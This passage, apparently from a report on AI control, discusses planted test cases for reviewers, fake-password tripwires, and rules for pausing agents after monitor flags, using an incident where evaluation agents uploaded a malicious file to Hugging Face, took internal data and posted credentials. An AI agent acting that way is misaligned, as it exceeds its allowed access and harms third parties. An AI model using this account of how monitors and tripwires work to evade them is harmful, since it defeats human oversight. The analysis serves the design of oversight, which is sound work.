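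Staff can plant test cases in ordinary traffic to check the whole pipeline, or directly in the reviewers' queue to check only the reviewers. If reviewers recognise 90% of the cases planted in their queue but only 40% of those planted in traffic, most of the missed cases were lost at the monitor or the filter, and more training for reviewers would not fix that.

Planted cases take up review time. If five of the 50 transcripts a team reads each week are planted, the team loses a tenth of its capacity and needs ten weeks to collect 50 results. Planting also makes bad cases less rare, which may keep reviewers more alert. But the detection rate may then fall below the measured rate if the company stops planting cases.

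A planted case can also lead staff to stop a real training run, so someone must know which cases are fake and step in before that happens. If that person steps in too early, the company learns that reviewers recognised the case but not whether they would have acted on it.

OpenAI plans to test its controls regularly with automated probes and to set tripwires based on deception. A tripwire might be a fake password that no legitimate task requires. Few harmless runs would try to use it, so it would raise few false alarms, but it would catch only agents that tried to use it.

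### Pausing when nobody can rule out danger

A correct flag is of little use if nobody answers it, or if the person who does is unsure what to do. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI changed its procedure for responding to flags. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag concerning activity, and it pages them at any hour for the most severe alerts. If the paged teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

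On 27 June, on-call staff traced an alert to a test and let the test continue. The new rule would have allowed this only if the alert was false, and it was not. But staff might still have called it false if they took "false positive" to mean activity that a cybersecurity test normally produces. The rule will work only if staff know that a flag can be correct even when its cause is familiar.

An agent can do a lot in the half hour it takes to notify someone and the further half hour it takes them to decide. On 11 July, agents uploaded a malicious file to Hugging Face at 04:35 UTC and obtained internal data three minutes later. By 05:04 they had posted working credentials to their message board. Alerting someone half an hour after the upload would have been too late to prevent this. But the agents did not run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers until 16:07, so pausing them within an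 hour of the upload would probably have prevented the more serious damage.

OpenAI is also working on a system that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers a page within a short time. This resembles the rule in *SARC* that a system must refuse an action when no manager responds. Ending a run can set staff back further than pausing it, because they may have to start over.

The cost of false pauses limits how often a company can use such rules. The break-even rule for reviews applies here too, with the cost of a pause in place of the cost of a review. Suppose pausing an evaluation costs $20,000 in idle computers and staff time, and a real incident would do $10 million of damage. Pausing is then worthwhile if more than one in 500 unresolved flags is correct, so the company should be willing to accept hundreds of false pauses for each justified one.

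If pausing a large training run costs $2 million, then by the same calculation, pausing is worthwhile only if at least one flag in five is correct. But sabotage of such a run could also do far more harm. If the damage would be $1 billion, the break-even point is again one in 500, so the high cost of pausing is not by itself a reason for a company to exempt its largest runs.

False pauses can also change how people behave. Suppose staff receive 100 false pages a week and can rule out 90 of them within the 30-minute deadline. The other ten lead to pauses, which at $20,000 each cost $200,000 a week. Engineers who keep losing work will want a higher threshold, and a responder close to the deadline has a reason to declare the flag false. OpenAI's plan does not include a target for false pauses. A company that adopted such a deadline could have someone else recheck a sample of the flags that responders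 dismissed just before it.

Pausing only part of the work would make each false alarm less disruptive. OpenAI is developing tools that can halt evaluations by type of workload, agent or task instead of all at once. But a pause can be too narrow. If staff had halted only the agent that uploaded the malicious file on 11 July, hundreds of other agents could have continued the attack.
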